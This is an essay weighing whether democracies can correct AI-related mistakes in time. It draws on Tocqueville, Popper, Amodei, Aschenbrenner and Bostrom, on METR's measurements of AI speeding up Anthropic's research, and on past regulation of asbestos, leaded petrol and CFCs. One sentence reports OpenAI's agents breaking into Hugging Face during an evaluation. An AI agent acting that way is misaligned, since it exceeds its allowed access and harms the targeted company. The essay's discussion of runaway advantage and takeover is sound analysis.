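# The speed of AI-driven change and the slowness of democratic correction

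## Democratic error correction and the objection from speed

Democratic error correction is the ability of a democracy to notice that a decision was wrong and to reverse or repair it, by a vote, a new law, a court ruling or public pressure. Political theorists have long counted this ability among the main arguments for democratic government, because it means that democracy does not depend on voters choosing well the first time. The argument now also appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some prominent figures in the field want democracies to lead in building the most powerful AI systems, and that position is more attractive if a democracy could later correct its mistakes.

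One objection is that democratic error correction may be too slow. Elections, statutes and court cases take years, whereas AI might change who holds power, or what governments can do, within months. If nobody can reverse such a change, a democracy could recognise its mistake and still be stuck with it. The strength of the objection depends partly on measurements of how fast AI-driven change and democratic correction happen. It also depends on what error correction needs to work, since the classic authors on the subject attached conditions to it.

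### Repairable mistakes in Tocqueville and Popper

In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville considered a democracy more likely to err than a monarch or a body of nobles. But he admired the Americans for, in Henry Reeve's translation, "their being able to repair the faults they may commit."

Tocqueville did not expect democracies to correct their mistakes quickly. When an acquaintance in Philadelphia told him that cheap spirits caused almost all crime in America, he asked why nobody taxed brandy. The man replied that legislators had often considered it, but they feared a revolt, and any member who voted for the tax would lose his seat. American statesmen assured Tocqueville that in such cases the experience of harm would eventually teach the people their true interests. He agreed that it often did, and explained that once a democracy has acknowledged a mistake, it rarely contains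 a powerful group with a lasting interest in preserving that mistake. He adds in a later chapter that democratic officials serve short terms and belong to no caste, so a bad magistrate does harm only while he holds office.

In the sentence directly before his praise of the Americans, however, he warns that a democracy learns the truth only by living through its mistakes, and that many countries "may forfeit their existence" while they wait to see the results. In the later chapter he makes this warning a condition, writing that democracy suits a community that can bear bad laws for a while and "await, without destruction, the general tendency of the legislation."

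Tocqueville thought the United States met this condition largely because of its location. The Union had no powerful neighbours and kept an army of 6,000 men, while France was still paying for two invasions. After a century, he guessed, a democracy would probably be richer and more populous than the despotic states around it, but it would have risked conquest far more often in that time. He added that a people must be able to trace its troubles to their causes, or it learns nothing from experience. His examples, Native American and South American peoples, reflect the prejudices of his time, but the requirement does not depend on them.

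Tocqueville's argument therefore holds only if, as he acknowledged, a democracy can survive its mistakes long enough to learn from them. The objection from speed is that AI might leave much less time for this than the early United States had with the Atlantic protecting it.

A century later the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper gave the idea a more exact form. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he developed his political philosophy in New Zealand in the late 1930s and early 1940s, in two works that he called his "war effort". In the longer one, *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he attacked the question "Who should rule?" In a later article, reprinted in The Economist's *From the archives*, Popper traced that question from Plato to Marx, who only offered new candidates, the workers or the capitalists. Popper wanted to ask instead how people can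 organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers do not do too much harm.

This gave him a simple test of government. In Der Spiegel (1987), he distinguished only two forms of state, those in which people can get rid of a government "without bloodshed" and those in which they cannot. A state's official name does not affect the result. Denmark and Norway pass although they are monarchies, while the German Democratic Republic failed despite its name.

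Popper's test has no time limit. A country passes whether it takes five months or five years to remove a disastrous government. Samuel Kuypers, who writes a newsletter on such questions, has proposed extending the test to deal with this. He points to the United States, where Congress, the President and the Supreme Court check one another so that errors can be corrected without violence, and observes that institutions which decide peacefully can still be "slow, wasteful, or poorly informed". He would therefore judge a system by how efficiently it replaces rulers as well as by whether it does so without violence. Delay is one kind of inefficiency, and the objection from speed concerns cases in which the delay becomes too long to bear.

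Popper's view of policy bears on AI at least as much as his view of elections. He favoured "piecemeal social engineering", in which a reformer changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what he expected, and adjusts. He rejected redesigning a whole society from a blueprint. When many things change at once, he argued, nobody can tell which change produced which effect, and planners who are fully committed to the blueprint tend to silence the complaints that would reveal their errors. Error correction in this sense begins before the mistake, with a decision to keep each step small enough to reverse. A technology that altered many institutions at once would undermine this practice even in a country whose elections worked perfectly.

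### The case for a democratic lead in AI

The best-known argument for democratic leadership in AI comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that democracies should have "the upper hand on the world stage" when "powerful AI" arrives. He uses this term for systems that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on their own, and run in millions of copies.

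He called his strategy for achieving this an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, quickly expand its computing capacity, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually be better off giving up the competition. Amodei called the optimistic outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

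He justified the strategy by the need to keep democracies from being overpowered and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian states. He did not cite democracies' ability to correct their errors. He comes closest to doing so in a passage on inequality, where he expects rich countries to spread the benefits of AI because their political institutions are "more responsive to their citizens". He also concedes that societies under the rule of law often break their promise of equal treatment, and hopes that AI will help them keep it. A reader can infer from this that democracies would also repair their errors in handling AI, but he does not say so.

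One part of the strategy could even make mistakes harder to correct. The coalition may settle for a temporary lead, but Amodei hopes it can turn its superiority into a "durable advantage". An arrangement that rivals cannot overturn preserves its founders' mistakes as well as what they got right.

In his second essay on the subject, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed on its publication day, 26 January, Amodei warned of AI-assisted repression that would be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would not. The warning suggests, by contrast, that democracies stay open to reform, and this is where he most clearly implies the claim about correctability.

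The same essay weakens the claim. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around those safeguards. Amodei adds that some of the safeguards are already eroding. He compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

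His approach to regulation is close to Popper's. He would begin with transparency rules for AI companies and add stronger laws as evidence of danger accumulates, partly because Anthropic's own voluntary rules sometimes drew lines that looked "silly in retrospect". This is a sensible way to avoid bad laws, but it depends on the evidence arriving before the harm.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling systems smarter than humans, put the case more urgently in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at knowledge work, as early as 2027. According to Kannegieter's (2024) review in the legal publication Lawfare, Aschenbrenner considered "the free world's very survival" to be at stake. In a chapter summary reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*,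 he wrote that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, would bring a "decisive economic and military advantage".

Aschenbrenner wrote that "our values are better" is not his only reason for fearing dictators with superintelligence. He believes in freedom and democracy because he does not know which values are right. This is close to Popper's starting point, that people are fallible and need a system that allows for it. Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to absorb the leading AI laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028, so he needed a reason to trust it with them. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes his reason, which is that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years and through crazy technological revolutions."

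That record is evidence of resilience, but it has limited relevance here. Railways, electricity and the telephone spread over decades, which left time for several rounds of legislation. The atomic bomb is the closest example of fast change. The United States built it in secret within a few years, and Congress passed its first law on atomic energy in 1946, a year after the bomb was used. Democratic institutions survived, but they had no part in the decision to use the bomb, which was the decision that most needed scrutiny.

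The two writers' remarks can be reconstructed as a full argument from correctability, roughly as follows. Nobody knows in advance which decisions about powerful AI will prove wrong. Democracies can dismiss the people who made those decisions and change course, while autocracies generally cannot, and AI may remove what chance they have of doing so. Powerful AI is therefore safer in democratic hands. This argument is stronger than anything quoted above from either writer.

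The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy for a different reason. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls the entente "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. He argues mainly that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race may not control what it has built. If he is right, the quality of the winner's institutions matters less than both writers suppose.

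### The premises of the objection

The objection from speed can grant that democracies correct their mistakes better than autocracies do. It concerns only whether they do so in time.

1. A democracy usually needs years to correct a serious mistake.
2. AI may bring about decisive changes within months, where a decisive change is one that settles who holds power or what later governments are able to do.
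3. Nobody can undo some of these changes once they have happened.
4. Therefore democratic correction fails where it matters most.

The conclusion depends on an assumption missing from the premises, that the fast changes are also the permanent ones. The objection has its full force only against changes that are both. If a welfare agency adopts a faulty AI system, thousands of people might lose benefits within weeks. Some of the harm may last, but the agency can switch the system off, restore payments and compensate most of the victims. If a civil service instead hands its work to AI over twenty years, until nobody remembers how to do it unaided, that might be very hard to reverse, but voters would have had several elections in which to oppose the change.

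Amodei describes at least two harms that might outpace democratic correction. The first is an attack with an engineered pathogen, which spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise on a large scale. He writes that unless they do so extremely quickly, much of the damage will already be done. The second is a runaway advantage. If each generation of AI helps design the next, the leading country may get so far ahead that others struggle to catch up. The pathogen case rests on well-understood biology, while the runaway advantage is a conjecture about how AI development will go. The objection relies more heavily on the runaway advantage because it would put political power itself beyond correction.

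The word "months" can also mislead, because AI's social consequences may lag behind its capabilities. In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but noted that many of its social consequences could take a few years longer. Democratic correction has to outpace those consequences, so a legislature has more time than a new capability's release date suggests if nobody has yet put the capability to use.

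### Earlier versions of the objection

The worry about speed is older than the debate about democracies and AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He argued that machines that learn can act so much faster than their operators that human control becomes ineffective in practice, even though people remain free in principle to criticise and stop them. He compared this to driving, where the car may hit a wall before the driver can see the danger and react. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine that nobody can interrupt in time should first be sure that its purpose is the one people really want.

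Wiener was thinking of a person operating a machine, where the delay was the operator's reaction time. In a democracy the delay is far longer, since someone has to notice the problem, convince others, win a majority and enforce the result. Wiener's remedy also differs from Tocqueville's, which relied on learning from mistakes, because Wiener thought that with some machines there would be no opportunity to learn.

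Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought politics into the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "takeoff" for the passage from AI of roughly human level to AI far beyond it, and distinguished three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which allows for new institutions, public movements and trial and error. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, which leaves people almost no time to deliberate. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and the objection from speed applies to this range. Bostrom thought that governments would then have some chance to respond but too little time to build new political systems, so they would have to use the ones they already had. His scenarios were theoretical, and he had no measurements of the kind now available, but this last point is useful in practice because the outcome of a moderate takeoff depends on laws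 and powers that exist before the trouble starts.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concerns systems that companies already sell. It describes how AI capabilities advance faster than legislation, and how an "evidence dilemma" makes this mismatch worse. Because evidence about risks emerges slowly, policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave the public exposed. Much of the delay thus occurs before any legislature acts. The report is good evidence that law lags behind AI, but a lag alone does not establish the objection. Laws have lagged behind most new technologies and later caught up, which was possible because the early harm did not remove the power to legislate.

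### Comparing the two speeds

*Correction time* runs from when a mistake is made until a remedy works in practice, so it continues after a president signs a law if no agency enforces the law yet. The *window for correction* runs from the same moment until nobody can undo the mistake. Correction succeeds when the correction time is shorter than the window.

A change is *irreversible* in the strict sense if it cannot be undone, and in the practical sense if it can be undone only through sacrifices that nobody able to act would accept.

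A hypothetical town council votes on 1 March to let a developer demolish a medieval market hall. Demolition starts on 1 June, so the window for correction is three months. Residents hear of the plan in April, spend May collecting signatures, and then go to court, which cannot rule before 1 September. The correction time is six months, so the hall is gone before the court can rule. Its loss is irreversible in the strict sense, because no one can bring back the original timbers. The developer then builds an underground car park on the site. The car park is irreversible in the practical sense, because engineers could remove it but no future council would spend the money.

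Claims about AI and permanence often concern permanence in the practical sense. Whether a change is permanent in that sense depends on who would have to pay to reverse it and how much, and the answer can change if the cost falls. The demolition example is also easier than the political case because the residents could look up the date, whereas a government that has made a mistake about AI may not know how long it has to correct it, or that its time is limited.

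The objection depends first on how fast AI produces changes that a later government would want to reverse. Test scores of new models are only indirect evidence of this speed. If such changes take decades, the objection fails. If they happen faster, the objection also depends on how slow democratic correction is, which should be measured by the quickest remedy that would work against the particular mistake. An emergency court order and a constitutional amendment are both forms of democratic correction, but the amendment can take years longer.

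When correction looks too slow, the first question is how permanent the change is, and in which of the two senses. Correcting a reversible mistake late is still worthwhile, despite the harm done in the meantime. The second question, which makes sense only after the first is answered, is what the democracy is being compared with. A democracy that corrects half of its serious errors in time may still be a safer holder of powerful AI than a dictatorship that corrects fewer, even though a dictatorship can sometimes change course overnight.

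Governments could change this result by preparing remedies in advance or deciding faster. Developers could change it by moving more slowly, as Amodei himself urged in September 2026. In the market hall case, an interim order in May would have kept the building standing until the court could rule, though it would not have repaired anything.

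## How fast AI is changing

The claim that AI may bring decisive changes within months can refer to what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, or how much power they shift from one group to another. These can change at very different speeds. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that could decide every asylum claim in a country. The capability exists once the system passes its tests. Use begins when the immigration ministry buys the system, and may take years to spread to every regional office. Power shifts if the system changes who controls the decisions. For instance, a minister might now be able to alter ten thousand rulings with one instruction, when she once needed several hundred officials to cooperate.

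Researchers measure AI's capability with standardised tests, and its use with surveys, sales figures and usage records. Power has no comparable index, so people usually infer it from capability or use, and either inference can be wrong.

### What AI systems can do

The best-known measure of AI capability over time is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs an AI system on the same tasks. Systems tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the system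 itself takes, or how long people can safely leave it unsupervised. METR published a note on the measure's limitations in January 2026 because such misreadings were common.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which the forum post *METR Time Horizons* converts into growth of about 3.3 times a year. In January 2026 METR revised its task set and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months, which means growth of about eight times a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using a stricter success rate of 80%.

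The measure no longer works well at the top of its scale. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable values beyond that. Testers can estimate a system's horizon well only if it passes some tasks and fails others. When a system passes nearly all of them, testers need longer tasks, and METR had few. The four-month figure therefore describes the trend only up to about the spring of 2026, and newer systems may have kept to it, exceeded it or fallen behind.

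Other measures also point to faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four capability metrics and tested which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem in steps before answering. The finding is less certain for tasks whose results are hard to check.

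That caveat applies to nearly all such measurements, because a benchmark needs answers that somebody can score. It can include a programming task with an automatic test, but not the task of persuading a hostile committee. An eightfold rise in time horizon suggests that rules written around what AI cannot do in January may be out of date by December, but it does not show an eightfold change in government or the economy.

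### METR's study of Anthropic

Public benchmarks also miss models companies have built but not released. METR examined some of these for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

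METR compared how steeply the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. From all its evidence, METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

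METR was confident that computing power had not caused the acceleration, since the compute used for training had not grown any faster than before. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this number very uncertain. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

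Much of the other evidence was weaker. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because people had given them little thought, and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Similar doubts apply to a survey that METR (2026) published in May, in which the median reported change in the value of respondents' work was between 1.4 and 2 times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that researchers' output must have more than doubled. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

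The estimate of 1.9 also depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make growth in the following year look faster by comparison. The statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not account for these uncertainties about method.

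Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can check the broad trend in the index, but they must largely trust METR on the 80% figure and on its finding that no major bottleneck was likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that finding either, since its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it depends on them for access.

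In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators there. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording sounded much more certain than the private wording.

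Anthropic did not dispute the main result. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes would show competitors how to go faster.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that automated research is the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study, and she concluded from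 the public version, the only one she saw, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was unsure. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, which people at Anthropic are best placed to make.

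### When progress would sustain itself

A doubled pace is serious, but the runaway advantage that Amodei describes requires more. AI would have to keep speeding up AI research, with each improvement producing a larger one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which this would happen. On their analysis, even AI that did all the research by itself might not be enough, because good ideas may become harder to find. This differs from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

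Their model begins with algorithmic efficiency. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable system with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Higher efficiency affects the next round of discoveries through two channels. It changes how hard further discoveries are, since the easy ones may be gone, and it yields more capable AI, which helps with the research. Economists express the strength of such effects as elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% rise in one quantity raises another by 0.5%. Progress in efficiency sustains its own acceleration if

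a + b × c > 1

where a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the flow of new discoveries, b is the effect of AI capability on that flow, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. The model holds everything else fixed, including the number of human researchers and the supply of chips.

The threshold is 1 because the rate of progress is the flow of discoveries relative to what researchers have already achieved. If discoveries double when efficiency doubles, the rate stays the same, but if they more than double, the rate rises and the next doubling comes sooner. With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.5 for c, the total is 0.8, so AI makes research faster than it would otherwise be, but progress still slows over time unless the company adds people or chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up even without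 more people or chips.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone has stayed well below 1, so a self-sustaining acceleration depends on the loop through AI capability. Using the Epoch index to measure capability, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each additional point would need to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on engineers' reported gains since the arrival of coding agents. These gains compound, so over ten points 9% multiplies productivity by about 2.4 and 15% by about 4. They concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, but they called the calculation rough and saw signs that the return was rising.

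The loop could also strengthen and then weaken. Suppose a research project consists of ten hours of coding and ten hours of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project takes half as long, and further improvements in coding can't shorten it. Shortages of data, chips or human judgement could limit progress in the same way. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress jumps and then stalls until AI starts to help with the remaining bottleneck.

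METR's finding does not overturn their conclusion, because METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing while its staff and chip supply were growing, whereas the model concerns what the next gain in capability would add if both stayed constant. A tool that doubled every researcher's output once would produce METR's result, and the company might then stay at the new pace indefinitely. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and the inequality above gives the condition for compounding.

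The finding makes the September estimate look less secure. METR saw newer models than those behind most of the reported gains, and it found that AI's contribution was growing over time with no clear bottleneck ahead. This makes it more likely that the true return has risen from 9% towards 15%, but doesn't establish that it has reached 15%. CNA also reports in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR.

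Better data could narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic showed METR historical data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, according to METR's account as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. So some of the data needed to test the model exists, but outside economists cannot use it.

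The economists also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as coding, parts of mathematics and optimising algorithms, but slowly at most other work. The loop inside the laboratory requires only the narrow capabilities, so an acceleration could continue for some time without much effect on the wider economy. METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, so it is as consistent with this picture as with a general acceleration.

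Cunningham and colleagues compare the possible transformation to the Enlightenment in scale, but they also expect that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially. Those constraints mainly affect systems that a company wants to sell or an agency wants to install. They do much less to slow a company that uses an unreleased model to design the next one. Institutions that lag behind AI may therefore lag furthest behind this internal development, where the acceleration begins.

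### How widely people use AI

Surveys of AI use show much slower change. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024 (Bonney et al., *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, 2024). The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, so newer figures are not comparable. On the wider question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*) and the economist Alex Tabarrok (*AI and Employment*). At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031. New technologies seldom spread at a steady rate, but even with much faster growth, reaching half would take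 years.

Counting the firms that use AI doesn't measure how much each one uses it. A bakery that drafts a monthly advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its fraud department around AI. In software, use has intensified quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These figures come from a company that sells coding agents, and they describe its keenest customers. Revenue is another indication of use, because customers pay more as they use more. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, but cautions that Anthropic was also taking market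 share from OpenAI, so its growth overstates the industry's.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built the leading argument for slow change on this difference between capability and use. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) divides technological progress into stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work to benefit from them. Speeding up the first stage does little to speed up the last. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first, because their buildings were still laid out around a central drive shaft. They needed decades to redesign factories, retrain workers and change management. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades as well, especially in medicine and other fields where errors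 can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. If this forecast is right, legislatures will have time to respond, as they did with the railways.

*AI as Normal Technology* also counts electricity as a normal technology, so the term is compatible with enormous effects. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), contributors to each work agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should look out for one. They still disagree mainly about how likely such a development is.

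The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the obstacles they describe are weakest inside an AI laboratory. Anthropic's engineers can use a new model before any customer has heard of it. They understand its faults, need no regulator's approval to write code with it, and can reorganise their work within weeks. Most of the delay that factories faced in adopting electricity disappears when the same company invents, makes and uses the technology.

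Even there, some of the old friction remains. Anthropic's code output per person rose eightfold and its staff reported working 12 times as fast, but measured progress did not quite double. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this gap, because faster work on one part of a process soon has to wait for the other parts. So far the evidence supports their view of the economy as a whole, though it also supports their critics' narrower point that one important sector can move much faster than the rest.

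### How much power AI shifts

Benchmarks and adoption surveys don't measure power. A tax office could use AI in every branch without changing who governs the country, while a single laboratory could use one unreleased system to gain an advantage that its rivals, or its own government, cannot match. The Census survey would count that laboratory as one firm that uses AI. Slow adoption is therefore poor evidence of safety against the harms that matter most to the objection, because a small number of systems controlled by a few people could cause them. OpenAI's agents were still part of an evaluation when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

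A laboratory that speeds up can extend its lead if its rivals do not. Suppose one laboratory leads another by six months, and both progress at the same rate. If only the leader doubles its pace, it makes two years of progress at the old rate over the next year while its rival makes one, and its lead grows from six months to eighteen. If both double their pace, the distance between them stays the same, and the rival can cover it in three months instead of six. Anthropic's acceleration alone is therefore no evidence of a runaway advantage. Showing one would also require evidence that its competitors are not accelerating, and METR's study covered only one company.

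A lead in AI capability also has to be turned into power that other people cannot resist. Military superiority requires weapons and forces that work together, and economic dominance requires customers. Both are subject to the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The delay is shorter where software can do most of the work, as in breaking into computer systems or monitoring a population through existing cameras. Claims about rapid shifts of power are more convincing if they describe a route of this kind. Anyone assessing the claim can then ask who gains which ability, how many other people must cooperate, and how soon those affected would notice.

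Noticing that AI progress has sped up may take much of the time available to respond. The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025. Anthropic first told the public of a less than twofold speed-up in August 2026, and METR's account appeared that November, thirteen months after the trend changed. Part of that delay was unavoidable, since nobody can identify a new trend from one or two models. The rest depended on when Anthropic chose to invite outsiders in and what it let them publish.

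## How long democracies take to correct a mistake

The public learned from METR's account of Anthropic's acceleration only that something had changed. Any democratic response was still to come. People who call democracy slow often measure only how long it takes to pass a law, which is one part of such a response.

### The stages of correction

A full correction has seven stages. Someone notices a harm, enough people accept that it results from a mistake, and a body that can act puts the matter on its agenda. That body decides on a remedy, the remedy takes effect, officials enforce it, and someone checks whether it works. Some stages can overlap, for instance when an agency hires inspectors before a law takes effect.

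Democracies take longest to notice a mistake when the harm is slow or hidden. Asbestos can cause cancer forty years after a worker breathes in the fibres. With AI, companies hold much of the evidence, and they may see a problem months before anyone else and have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

After people notice a harm, they may still disagree about its cause, or think the benefits justify it. Companies that profit from a product can fund research that prolongs these disagreements. But some doubts are reasonable, and legislators sometimes have good reason to wait for better evidence.

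A legislature sits for a limited number of days, so only some issues reach its agenda. An issue that worries most voters may be the top concern of very few, and committees may fight over which of them should handle it.

How long a decision takes depends largely on how many people have to agree. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls those whose consent a change requires "veto players", and argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that change becomes harder as their number grows and their aims diverge. A British government with a secure majority faces few of them, whereas an American bill normally has to satisfy the House of Representatives, sixty of the hundred senators and the president.

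A new law rarely applies immediately, because companies need time to comply and officials need time to write technical standards. Enforcement then takes staff, money and legal authority, and a court may suspend the law while it hears a challenge. If later checks show that the remedy has failed, the process returns to an earlier stage.

Speeding up one stage of a correction saves time only in proportion to that stage's share of the total. If a correction takes sixty months and six of those are spent in the legislature, doubling the legislature's speed would save only three months.

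### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects cases of late regulation. In the asbestos case, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in two thirds of the longest-serving employees. Ministers introduced dust rules the next year, but these covered only part of the industry, and inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1968. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's warning. In the early 2020s mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, still killed more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

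The long delay over leaded petrol came at the acceptance stage. American companies began selling it in 1923, and in 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. The Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, where the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead from exhausts would poison people so gradually that nearly every car would use the fuel before the public noticed. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research, most of which the industry then paid for and controlled. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and ended its sale for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after the conference.

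Governments acted faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, because substitutes were cheap. Replacing them in refrigerators was harder. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Under it, rich countries stopped producing CFCs by 1996, 22 years after the first warning. Although the remedy worked, the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not recover until about the 2060s.

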